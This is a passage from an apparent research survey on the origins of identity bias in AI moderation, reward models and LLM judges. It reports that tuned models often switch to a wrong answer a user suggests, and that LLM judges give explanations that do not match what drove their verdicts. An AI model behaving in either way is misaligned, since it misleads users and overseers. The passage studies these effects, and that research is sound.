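Some biases barely appear in base models' answers. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how easily irrelevant cues change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In one version, the user says the answer is probably C. Other versions add an irrelevant fact or make it look as if the model has already given a wrong answer. The researchers counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but incorrectly, in the way the cue suggested, when it was added.

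Llama 3.1 8B switched to the suggested answer 11 times before tuning and about 5,950 times after. In four of the five model families, the base model switched between 0.2% and 4% as often as the tuned one. These raw counts could mislead if the base models could answer fewer of the questions. OLMo 2's switching rates avoid that problem because they include only questions the model could answer. The rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, another name for instruction tuning.

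A latent bias could explain this, as it seems to explain Mistral's certainty effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested whether the base models' internal activity predicted which prompts would later make the tuned model switch. They found a weak signal from pretraining that tuning made much stronger. In the four families where switching was rare before tuning, the cue raised the test's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09 compared with the same questions without a cue. In tuned models, the equivalent internal signal was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance.

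Qwen2.5 was the exception, with about 5,580 switches by its base model and about 3,680 by its tuned model. One possible reason is that Qwen's developers had used earlier, tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. If so, a base model can inherit behavior that another model acquired in post-training, and a comparison of base and tuned versions will trace that behavior to pretraining instead of the other model's post-training.

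None of the cues concerned identity, but they could still matter in moderation. For example, a prompt might include a user's report that the post is hateful, and people might report some groups' posts more readily than others'. The experiment did not test such prompts.

Preference tuning produced the other effect. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a user message saying that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the user requests. One is harmless, such as inventing a card game, and the other harmful, such as planning a terrorist attack. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. A neutral model should give heads and tails equal probability.

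The score is the probability of the outcome that leads to the harmless task minus the probability of the other outcome, averaged over 400 versions of the message. Nguyen varied the order of the tasks and which task was paired with heads, so a general tendency to choose "heads" or the first task cannot produce a positive score.

In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Instruct line, the base model scored 0.10, meaning it gave the harmless outcome a 55% chance. Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed this. Preference tuning with DPO then raised the score to 0.40, or a 70% chance. In the parallel OLMo 3 Think line, whose models are trained to reason at length, the score stayed near the base model's at every stage, including DPO.

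Nguyen suggests that the difference comes from the comparisons used for preference tuning. The Instruct line's comparisons rank ordinary chat responses, while the Think line's rank a stronger reasoner's output above a weaker one's. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the content of the comparisons matters more than the use of DPO. But the two lines also differ in other ways, and Nguyen did not swap their preference data to test this.

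The base model already preferred the harmless outcome before tuning. When Nguyen estimated the model's prediction at each layer, this preference reached 0.31 late in the network before the final layers reduced it to 0.10. Supervised fine-tuning largely removed this hidden preference, and DPO then produced a stronger one that remained in the output. The preference is also easy to change. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on bad advice about extreme sports or finance turned its small preference for the harmless outcome into one for the harmful outcome.

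### Whose ratings of offensiveness a model matches

The closest evidence on moderation comes from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), which examined whose judgments language models reproduce. The study tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 matched pairs of base and tuned models. The models rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, the politeness of 3,718 emails and the intimacy of 1,992 tweets on five-point scales. The study compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education.

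Averages can hide differences between groups. Four men and four women rated one of the comments, and both groups had the same average. But the men all chose the second or third rating, while two of the women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compared the share of people in a group who chose each rating with the probability that a model gave it. They used the earth mover's distance (EMD), which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other:

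EMD = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + |*P*₃ − *Q*₃| + |*P*₄ − *Q*₄|

*Pₖ* is the probability that the model gives to rating *k* or lower, and *Qₖ* is the share of the group that chose *k* or lower. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so similarity is 1 − EMD/4, where 1 is a perfect match.

For the comment above, Llama 70B put most of its probability on the third and fourth ratings. Its values of *P* were 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99, and the men's values of *Q* were 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The differences add up to 0.97, which gives a similarity of 0.76 to the men's ratings, compared with 0.64 to the women's.

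When the prompt mentioned no demographic group, all the base models and most of the tuned ones matched White annotators better than Black annotators. Across the three tasks, the average gap in similarity was 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in tuned ones. The larger gap is equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability by one point on the scale. On offensiveness alone, the gap in tuned models was 0.023, and 9 of the 12 tuned models were closer to White annotators.

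These figures suggest that models inherit a tilt towards White annotators from pretraining and that tuning roughly halves it. But part of the gap comes from the number of people who rated each text. Suppose five White annotators each choose a different rating and the only Black annotator chooses the middle one. A model that gives every rating a 20% chance will have a similarity of 1 to the White annotators and 0.7 to the Black annotator, even though it favours no rating. Many texts in the study had only one Black annotator, and the base models spread their probability almost evenly across the ratings.

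Occhipinti and colleagues corrected for this by randomly keeping one rating per group for each text. The gaps in base models then shrank substantially and a few reversed, but most of these models still favoured White annotators over Black ones. The gaps in tuned models also shrank, but all of these models still favoured White annotators. A second check, using only the most probable rating, gave similar results. The evidence of bias towards White annotators is therefore stronger for tuned models than for base models, and the fall from 0.089 to 0.047 is not good evidence that tuning reduced it.

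Tuning changed other defaults. Base models' ratings were generally closest to those of the oldest annotators, while most tuned models' ratings were closest to those of the youngest. Neither kind of model matched men's ratings noticeably better than women's.

### Asking a model to judge as a Black annotator

A platform might try to correct the bias by telling the model whose judgment to reproduce. Occhipinti and colleagues added a demographic profile to the prompt, such as a race or a race and gender, and measured whether the model's ratings moved closer to that group's.

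In base models, the profile increased the average similarity for every group. In tuned models, it increased similarity for White annotators and men but reduced it for Black and Asian annotators and for women. The largest reduction for a single characteristic was for Black annotators, at 0.033 over the three tasks (95% interval 0.020 to 0.048). On offensiveness the reduction was 0.074, and for Black women it was 0.087. Rewording the prompt so that the model states the profile itself did not remove the effect.

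The average ratings help to explain what happened. The table shows ratings of offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Group's difference from the average annotator | Effect of the profile on base models | Effect of the profile on tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
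| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

Black annotators found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, but a Black annotator profile raised tuned models' offensiveness ratings by about 1.5 times the real difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile also raised the models' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype of the group as easily offended.

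Exaggeration alone would not worsen the match with Black annotators' ratings. Those ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, so if a model's ratings started at that average and rose by 0.080, they would end 0.028 too high, which is closer than where they started. The tuned models' ratings must therefore have been too high already, or the profile must have raised them for the wrong comments. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more similarity the model lost (correlation −0.93).

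The base models' improvement also does not show that they had learned how a particular group judges offensiveness. Without a profile, they overrated offensiveness for everyone, and most profiles lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings in general. The harm after tuning is still a real difference between the two kinds of model, because both received the same profiles with the same comments.

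Occhipinti and colleagues name instruction tuning as a possible source, but their comparison cannot separate it from preference tuning because released models such as OLMo 3 Instruct have been through both. Testing OLMo's intermediate checkpoints would help separate the two. Larger models matched annotators better overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones did.

If the result carries over to moderation, a platform that tries to protect Black users from over-flagging by asking a tuned model to judge as a Black annotator could instead flag more posts at the same threshold. The study measured whose judgments a model matches. It did not sort the comments by the commenters' race or dialect, so it can't show whose posts the model wrongly flags.

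### Different biases, different origins

The case for inheritance is strongest for stereotyped associations, because they form early in pretraining, follow the wording of the corpus and change little afterwards. A guard model could therefore inherit a link between a group's name and hostility, although Steed and colleagues found that labelled moderation examples can strengthen or outweigh it.

Cognitive biases depend on both pretraining and later tuning. The base model largely determines their pattern, and tuning brings them out. Tuning mostly creates the tendencies to follow irrelevant cues and to prefer harmless outcomes, though base models show faint traces of them. Even a bias introduced by tuning may come from the pretraining of a reward model used in that tuning.

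Later tuning induced the harm from a Black annotator profile, at least in the models tested. The default tilt towards White annotators may be inherited from pretraining, but the numbers of annotators were too uneven to estimate its size in base models precisely enough to tell whether tuning weakened or strengthened it.

None of these experiments counted false positives or missed abuse by group. A direct test would fine-tune two base models on each of two sets of moderation labels, repeat the training with several random seeds, and compare each group's error rates.

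## Reward models, LLM judges and the comparison with hate speech detection

Some researchers use findings about hate speech detectors to explain bias in reward models, which score answers during preference tuning. Detectors flag the names of some minority groups too often, and some reward models give names for minority groups very low scores. If similar skews in the training data explain both, preference tuning could introduce a bias that the base model did not have.

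### Scores for one-word answers

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard, all built from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or other short string that a model processes as one unit. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000.

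A small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and "wonder". Its lowest-scoring tokens included "Hitler", "murderers" and several slurs, but also "blacks". A small Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. Most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score.

The name of any group is an odd answer to this question, and many people consider "blacks" and "homosexuals" disrespectful. Establishing a disparity would also require the scores of comparable words such as "whites" and "heterosexuals".

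A second test used human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th out of roughly 7,500 items, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. "Human sexual activity" fell almost as far, from 45th to 5,913th, so the models may give low scores to many subjects that often come up in unsafe requests. The website's rankings are also a poor standard for human values in general, because its users do not represent the wider population and saw pictures that the models did not.

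Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers that the small Gemma-based model scored very low. "Jews" appeared in such answers both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A low score is correct for the worst thing, because the answer would be antisemitic. Low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group, which the researchers call linguistic erasure. However, the answers also contained programming terms, which score badly on their own, so the search does not show how much "Jews" contributed to the low scores.

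### The argument from hate speech detection

Christian and colleagues think the low scores probably come from the preference data, and compare them with the over-flagging of identity terms by hate speech detectors. Their explanation, and the concern that the bias will spread to other models, depend on four claims:

1. Detectors over-flag identity terms because these terms appear mostly in abusive training examples.
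2. Identity terms in preference data appear mostly in unsafe or rejected answers.
3. Training on these comparisons teaches a reward model to give low scores to identity terms.
4. A low score for a term on its own predicts lower scores for longer texts that contain it.

The claim about detectors has experimental support from Dixon and colleagues' rebalancing, although that removed only part of the disparity.

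The claim about rejected answers is an inference, and Christian and colleagues give no count to support it. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) searched three preference datasets for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary". They found 1,043 examples in SHP (Reddit posts and comments), 250 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 12 in OASST. These totals do not separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

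Some of the examples fit the explanation. Ovalle and colleagues found insults and sexual material in HH-RLHF that served to demonstrate refusals. If a user asks for an insulting joke about transgender people, the rejected answer may tell the joke while the preferred one declines without repeating the word "transgender". But the SHP examples included debates about transgender athletes, which fit less well because both answers are likely to mention the group.

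Even separate totals for chosen and rejected answers could mislead, because a reward model learns from the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose "gay" appears in 1,000 comparisons, in both answers 800 times, only in the rejected answer 150 times and only in the chosen answer 50 times. The word appears in 950 rejected answers and 850 chosen ones, which looks nearly balanced. But in the 200 comparisons where only one answer contains the word, that answer was rejected 75% of the time.

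A reward model whose only input was whether an answer contained "gay" would learn to score answers with the word about 1.1 points lower, because a gap of ln 3 (about 1.1) corresponds to a 75% chance of losing. Adding 100 comparisons in which only the chosen answer contains the word would remove the penalty. The relevant count is therefore the number of comparisons in which only one answer contains an identity term, split by whether that answer wins.

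Developers could create this skew while trying to remove another bias. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) address biased judgments by training a model on rejected answers that contain irrelevant features, so that it learns not to reward those features. The biases they list include reactions to gender and race cues. If a developer added such cues only to rejected answers, the model could learn to penalise the cues themselves.

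### From one word to a whole answer

A reward model normally scores full answers, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-token answers limit what they can conclude. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) instead put short statements of identity at the start of full answers. They trained most of their reward models on SHP, a dataset in which Reddit users' upvotes determine which comment counts as better. They gave each model two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". An unbiased model should choose each copy half the time.

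A reward model built from Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice chose the "woman" copy 90% of the time and "I am black" over "I am white" 79% of the time. These preferences could outweigh the quality of the advice. When the researchers added "I am a woman" to only the worse of two different answers, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 61%.

An identity term can therefore raise the score of a full answer, so a reward model will not necessarily penalise every text that names a minority group. This is consistent with the low score for "blacks", because the reward models were different and "I am black" describes the speaker rather than the subject.

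The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Models trained on HH-RLHF generally preferred answers that did not state an identity, and tended to favour "I am white" over "I am black", though the results for race were noisy. The answers in that dataset are machine-written, so a claim to be a person of any race may have been unusual.

The statements changed accuracy by about 10% on average for models trained on the full HH-RLHF dataset, and much less for those trained only on its harmlessness comparisons. This is some evidence against the theory that harmlessness training causes identity bias, but it doesn't directly refute it, because harmlessness comparisons may teach a model to avoid discussing a group without affecting how it treats a speaker who belongs to one.

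### Base model or preference data?

Kumar and colleagues also tested the base models by prompting them to choose the better of two answers. Their preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly preferred "I am white" to "I am hispanic", while Falcon-7B had the opposite preference. After training on the Reddit comparisons, the reward models all favoured "I am a woman" over "I am a man", and their preferences about race also became more alike.

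The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from preference training. They measured base models' preferences through a prompt and reward models' preferences through scores, so part of the change may come from the difference in method. The similarity among the trained models is stronger evidence, because the researchers measured them all the same way.

Christian and colleagues' own results suggest a larger role for the base model. The same developer trained the two small reward models on the same preference data, but "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring tokens in one and "homosexuals" in the other. The preference data alone cannot explain this difference. However, the models' vocabularies also differ. A word that is one token in Gemma may be several in Llama, and the search would then have missed it.

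They also looked for taboo words among the answers to which the Gemma models themselves assigned the lowest probability, and did not find the pattern they had seen in the reward models. This could mean that the low scores arise during reward training. But the least probable answers were mostly foreign words and fragments of code, and a word can be more probable than these and still have strongly negative associations.

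The same five researchers and two others then examined the base model's influence directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals (such as "freedom" and "success"), and "communion" covers relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 prompts about the worst thing.

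The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two language models directly, they treated the difference between them as if a reward had produced it. If *π₁* and *π₂* are the two models, the implicit reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* is:

*r(x, y)* = *c(x)* + *β* × log [*π₂(y|x)* / *π₁(y|x)*]

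Here *π(y|x)* is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *β* sets the scale, and *c(x)* is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect the ranking. The formula follows from the usual method of preference tuning, which makes high-reward answers more likely while keeping the model close to its starting point. If the second model gives an answer a higher probability than the first, one can describe the change as the result of a positive reward.

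This formula gives too much weight to answers that neither model would produce. If an answer's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, but the change has no practical effect. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities, *p* and *q*:

Weighted score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

A rise from 10% to 40% now scores 0.35, while the rise from one in a trillion scores close to zero. In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, and "Love" scored lower than every other token except a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons of Llama and Gemma models.

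To control for the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and training settings for each pair. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 or more comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it.

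That number is not a general threshold. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a clear gap between them after more than 630,000, although that developer's method deliberately preserved more of the base model. None of the experiments measured attitudes to identity groups, so they cannot show whether low scores for "blacks" or "homosexuals" come from pretraining.

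Kumar and colleagues' models became more alike after training on Reddit datasets with roughly 10,000 comparisons each, far fewer than 100,000. This may be because the Reddit data gave a strong signal about personal statements, since the models preferred any statement of identity to none. By contrast, few comparisons probably involve a choice between freedom and love. Preference data may override the base model's tendencies only on matters it addresses consistently. If so, the base model would matter most for groups that preference datasets rarely mention.

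### Bias against gender-diverse people through alignment

Ovalle and colleagues tracked identity bias through several stages of training. They compared each of two Pythia and two Llama base models with three tuned versions: one with instruction tuning, one with DPO and one with both. The DPO training used the three preference datasets they had searched for identity terms.

The models continued 90,000 prompts such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier then labelled each continuation as showing positive, neutral or negative regard for the person. The table gives the share of negative continuations about transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people minus the share about men and women, in percentage points.

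| Model | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone reduced the gap in both Pythia models, hardly changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. With both kinds of tuning, the gap grew in three of the four models and stayed the same in the fourth. The tuned Llama 13B produced some continuations about hardship or rejection where the base version's were neutral.

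All four base models already had the bias, so it is at least partly inherited. But their gaps ranged from 3.9 to 14.7 points, compared with only 13.1 to 15.5 after both kinds of tuning, so the shared tuning seems to have influenced the final size of the bias more than the base model did. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning on only the chosen answers may teach a model to reproduce harmful material in them, because the model never sees the rejected answers for contrast. They did not test this by changing the data. The classifier may also have judged text about gender-diverse people too harshly, which would inflate the gaps.

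The researchers then used an implicit reward to examine what DPO had changed. They took stigmatising sentences such as "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" and made a second version of each about a group such as cisgender people. For each version in 15,600 pairs, they divided the probability the tuned model gave it by the probability the same model gave it before DPO. A higher ratio means a higher implicit reward. In seven of the eight models tuned with DPO, the version about gender-diverse people had the higher reward in 58% to 92% of pairs. In the eighth, the share was close to 50%.

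This result also suggests that scores for single words may not predict scores for whole texts. If DPO had simply taught the models to avoid the word "transgender", they would have given lower rewards to stigmatising sentences that contained it, but most gave higher ones. A reward model could therefore penalise a group's name as an answer while still favouring hostile claims about the group, although no study discussed here has shown both effects in the same model.

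The models' choices were only weakly related to their preferences before DPO, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.21 for the Llama models and −0.37 to −0.01 for the Pythia models. Ovalle and colleagues interpret the positive correlations as evidence that some bias carried over. But a correlation of 0.21 explains less than 5% of the variation, so most of the pattern in the implicit rewards must have another source.

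### Matched-pair tests of LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares texts in place of a person. Developers use them to evaluate other models and to produce preference data. A platform also uses an LLM judge when it puts its moderation policy in a prompt and has a model assess posts.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two answers or stories. Each text had a label describing its supposed author, such as "Black" or "White". The researchers swapped the labels and measured the change in how often each model chose the first text.

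Gender labels changed this share by no more than six percentage points, with no consistent direction. Ethnicity labels also had small, mixed effects, the largest being eight points in favour of the Black label. By contrast, labelling one author educated and the other uneducated changed the share by up to 74 points. With only 100 pairs from each of two datasets, the study could have missed a modest gender or ethnicity bias. The tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old.

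The judges' explanations did not reliably reflect their behaviour. Ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations for one dataset, but swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only three points. Several other judges changed their verdicts when the author's age changed, but age never appeared in their explanations.

More recent models sometimes favour marginalised groups. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used 697 scenarios in six areas, including content moderation and hiring. Each scenario described two people with identical qualifications or circumstances but different identities, such as an upper-class white man and a working-class Black woman. The researchers asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both what was *likely* to happen and what *should* happen.

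When the models predicted different outcomes for the two people, they usually predicted the better one for the historically privileged person. They were much more likely to treat the two people equally when making the decision themselves. In content moderation, the average share of equal outcomes was 47 percentage points higher for decisions than for predictions. This test may be easier than real moderation, because a model that sees both people side by side can detect that only their identities differ, whereas a platform usually assesses one post at a time.

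In hiring and housing, the prompt required the model to choose one person, and all six models favoured whoever was listed first. The main test always listed the privileged person first, so this order effect could look like discrimination. Bhargava and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the order reversed.

Scores ran from −1, if the model always favoured the marginalised person, to +1, if it always favoured the privileged one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's hiring choices, the average over both orders was −0.11, and the effect of position was 0.80. A score of +0.69 with the privileged person first and −0.91 with that person second would give these figures. Someone who tested only the original order would have found a strong preference for privileged candidates, although the model slightly favoured marginalised ones on average. When averaged over both orders, all six models leaned towards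 the marginalised candidate in hiring.

That lean does not look like a simple copy of historical hiring discrimination, so later training is a plausible source. But the study did not test base models or change any training data, and pretraining text also contains many arguments for fairness. Both studies stated identities explicitly, so they could have missed bias against a dialect. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Mire and others in which reward models penalised African American English.

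### The experiment that would decide

The most direct test of Christian and colleagues' explanation would be to train reward models from the same base model on different versions of a preference dataset. Researchers would count the comparisons in which only one answer contains an identity term, then add comparisons until answers with each term won as often as they lost. A control version would contain the same number of extra comparisons on similar subjects but without identity terms, as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

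Rebalancing alone would not identify the cause. If the base model already associated "gay" with bad answers, balanced comparisons could still teach the reward model to drop that association, and the penalty would shrink even though the original preference data had not caused it. Kumar and colleagues' remedy has the same limitation. They trained a model on three copies of each comparison with random identity statements added, which greatly reduced the statements' effect on accuracy. This shows that more varied data can correct the bias, but not where the bias came from.

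The experiment therefore needs another version of the dataset, without any comparisons in which only one answer contains an identity term. A reward model trained on it would receive almost no direct information about whether to penalise the term. The two explanations predict different results:

| Version of the preference data | If preference data causes the low scores | If the base model causes them |
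|---|---|---|
| Original | Low scores | Low scores |
| Unrelated comparisons added | Low scores | Low scores |
| Identity terms rebalanced | Low scores mostly disappear | Low scores may shrink |
| One-sided mentions removed | Low scores mostly disappear | Low scores remain |

If removing the one-sided mentions reduced the penalty only partly, say by half, both sources would probably be contributing. Researchers should repeat the training with several random seeds and at least two base models, as in the crossing experiments. They should also start from both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each model, because a penalty that appears only in the tuned versions may have entered before the reward model's training on comparisons began.

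To find out whether the one-word test is useful, researchers should score each identity term alone and in full answers that differ only in the group they name. They should do this with friendly, neutral and hostile answers. A fair reward model would give low scores to hostile answers about any group without penalising harmless mentions. Researchers also need to include terms for majority groups as a comparison, and should leave a few terms out of the rebalancing to see whether a correction for "gay" also helps with "lesbian".

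The cost should be modest, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* used models with two or three billion parameters and at most 106,000 comparisons. Writing suitable comparisons may be harder, because if every added answer is a bland compliment to a minority group, the reward model may learn to reward compliments and still penalise an ordinary sentence about someone's gay neighbour.

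In a final stage, researchers would tune a copy of the same language model with each reward model, then have the tuned models moderate the same labelled posts. Comparing their false positive and false negative rates would show whether a penalty in the reward model affects moderation.

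## How policies, prompts, thresholds and review create disparities

The possible causes of disparities discussed so far are mostly things a model learned. A platform can also change how it treats different groups without retraining the model, because it chooses the threshold, writes the policy and the prompt, and decides which posts a person will check.

### What a higher threshold does

Suppose 12% of one group's harmless posts score above 0.5 and 3% score above 0.8, while the figures for another group are 6% and 1%. The table shows the effect of raising the platform's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8.

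| Threshold | False positive rate, first group | False positive rate, second group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 1% | 2 points | 3 |

The difference between the two groups' rates of wrongly flagged posts shrinks, but the ratio between those rates grows. If each group publishes 100,000 harmless posts, the number wrongly flagged falls from 18,000 to 4,000 in total. Both groups benefit, but the first group's share of the mistakes rises from two-thirds to three-quarters.

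If two groups' scores form bell curves of the same shape, but one group's average is slightly higher, the ratio between the shares of each group scoring above a threshold grows as the threshold rises. An auditor who compares the ratios before and after a platform raises its threshold could conclude that the model has become more biased, although its weights have not changed.

A higher threshold also misses more abuse, and the extra misses may fall unevenly. Suppose abuse of one group is mostly explicit and abuse of another is mostly implied, which detectors tend to score lower. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector might catch 90% of the abuse of the first group and 75% of the abuse of the second. At 0.8, it might catch 80% and 35%. The gap in missed abuse would then grow from 15 percentage points to 45, even as the gap in false positives shrinks.

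If two groups' harmless posts have the same distribution of scores, a single threshold gives both groups the same false positive rate, but separate thresholds can create a gap. Suppose harmless posts in two languages both scored like the first group's posts in the table. A platform that used a threshold of 0.5 for one language and 0.8 for the other would wrongly flag 12% of harmless posts in the first language and 3% in the second.

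In January 2025, Meta announced that it would set a much higher confidence threshold for its systems to remove a post. This should reduce false positives for every group, but outsiders cannot calculate how it affects disparities between groups without the posts' confidence scores.

### What the written policy protects

Even a perfect detector reproduces the distinctions in the policy it enforces. Meta's Hateful Conduct policy bans insults about mental illness that target people for a protected characteristic such as religion. In January 2025, Meta added an exception for claims of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate about these subjects. A detector that followed the revised policy exactly would flag "Muslims are mentally ill" and accept "gay people are mentally ill". A matched-pair test would show a large disparity that better training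 data would not remove, because the detector would be enforcing the rule correctly.

A policy also determines which groups are protected. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, has asked the public whether Meta's rules sufficiently protect refugees, migrants and asylum seekers, according to Digital Watch's *Meta's oversight board seeks public input on immigration posts*. One case behind the consultation involved a Polish far-right coalition's post containing a racially offensive term. In another case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board found that a deepfake contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up.

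Platforms must also decide whether their rules should treat all groups alike or take history and power into account. A group-neutral rule that bans "women are disgusting" also bans "men are disgusting". Users can predict how it will apply, and moderators do not need to know who wrote a post. The platform also avoids ranking groups by disadvantage, which would be difficult across countries. Christians, for example, are a large majority in Brazil and a small minority in Pakistan.

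The case for considering history and power is that the same words can do different amounts of harm. A call to expel a small minority with a history of persecution is a more credible threat than the same call aimed at a dominant majority. A neutral rule can also have unequal effects. Suppose 2% of one group's posts contain a reclaimed slur and almost none of another group's do. A platform that bans the slur in every context will remove 2% of the first group's posts. These removals all follow the policy, but the community itself might consider every one of them a mistake.

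But a rule that depends on the speaker's identity is hard to enforce when the platform does not know that identity, and asking users to prove their race or sexuality would create other problems. People also disagree about which groups hold power, and a member of a dominant group can still be the target of serious abuse. A platform could adopt a neutral rule with an exception for reclaimed slurs, but its moderators would still have to recognise when a slur is being reclaimed.

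The choice of policy affects how to interpret an audit such as Rozado's. Flagging insults to women more often than the same insults to men is an error under a neutral policy, but a policy that gives women more protection would require some difference.

Policies can also change between audits. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks chatbots to reproduce Wikipedia text about 421 social issues and records refusals. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But GPT-4.1's refusals of text related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025 without any announcement. The system cannot show whether a new policy, a separate filter or an update to the model caused the increase. A researcher who tested GPT-4.1 only once might have attributed the refusals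 to its original training.

### Adding definitions to a prompt

When a platform puts its policy in a prompt, it can try to correct a disparity by explaining the rule better. Chance and Chang tested this with reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Nearly all came from Twitter or DynaHate, a hate speech dataset. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and a majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

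The researchers tested eight language models, with Perspective as an older baseline. Four were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The others were the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama. Chance and Chang compared each system's answers with the majority label using Cohen's kappa:

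κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance. Across the three slurs, the values ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every value was negative, and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04.

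WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. However, its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and a tweet on its own is not a request. The result is a reason not to use WildGuard on social media posts, but it does not show that it fails at its intended job.

Chance and Chang then compared two prompts. In the first, they asked the model whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. In the second, they defined both terms and told the model to assume that the post's author belonged to the community. They measured F1 for identifying reclaimed posts, a score that combines precision and recall. A system scores 1 if it finds every reclaimed post without labelling any derogatory post as reclaimed.

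With the second prompt, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The improvements may not come from the definitions alone, because the second prompt also supplied the author's assumed identity, which the annotators had assumed too. Omni-Moderation's result may not hold for the public service, which normally returns scores rather than written answers to a prompt.

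Chance and Chang did not vary the prompt for WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 and describe both as impossible to steer. That is too strong for Llama Guard, because a platform can rewrite the model's list of rules.

### Why ShieldGemma's improvement is misleading

ShieldGemma returns the probability that a post violates a written policy. Chance and Chang changed its hate speech policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation, instead of giving the model the second prompt. The model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

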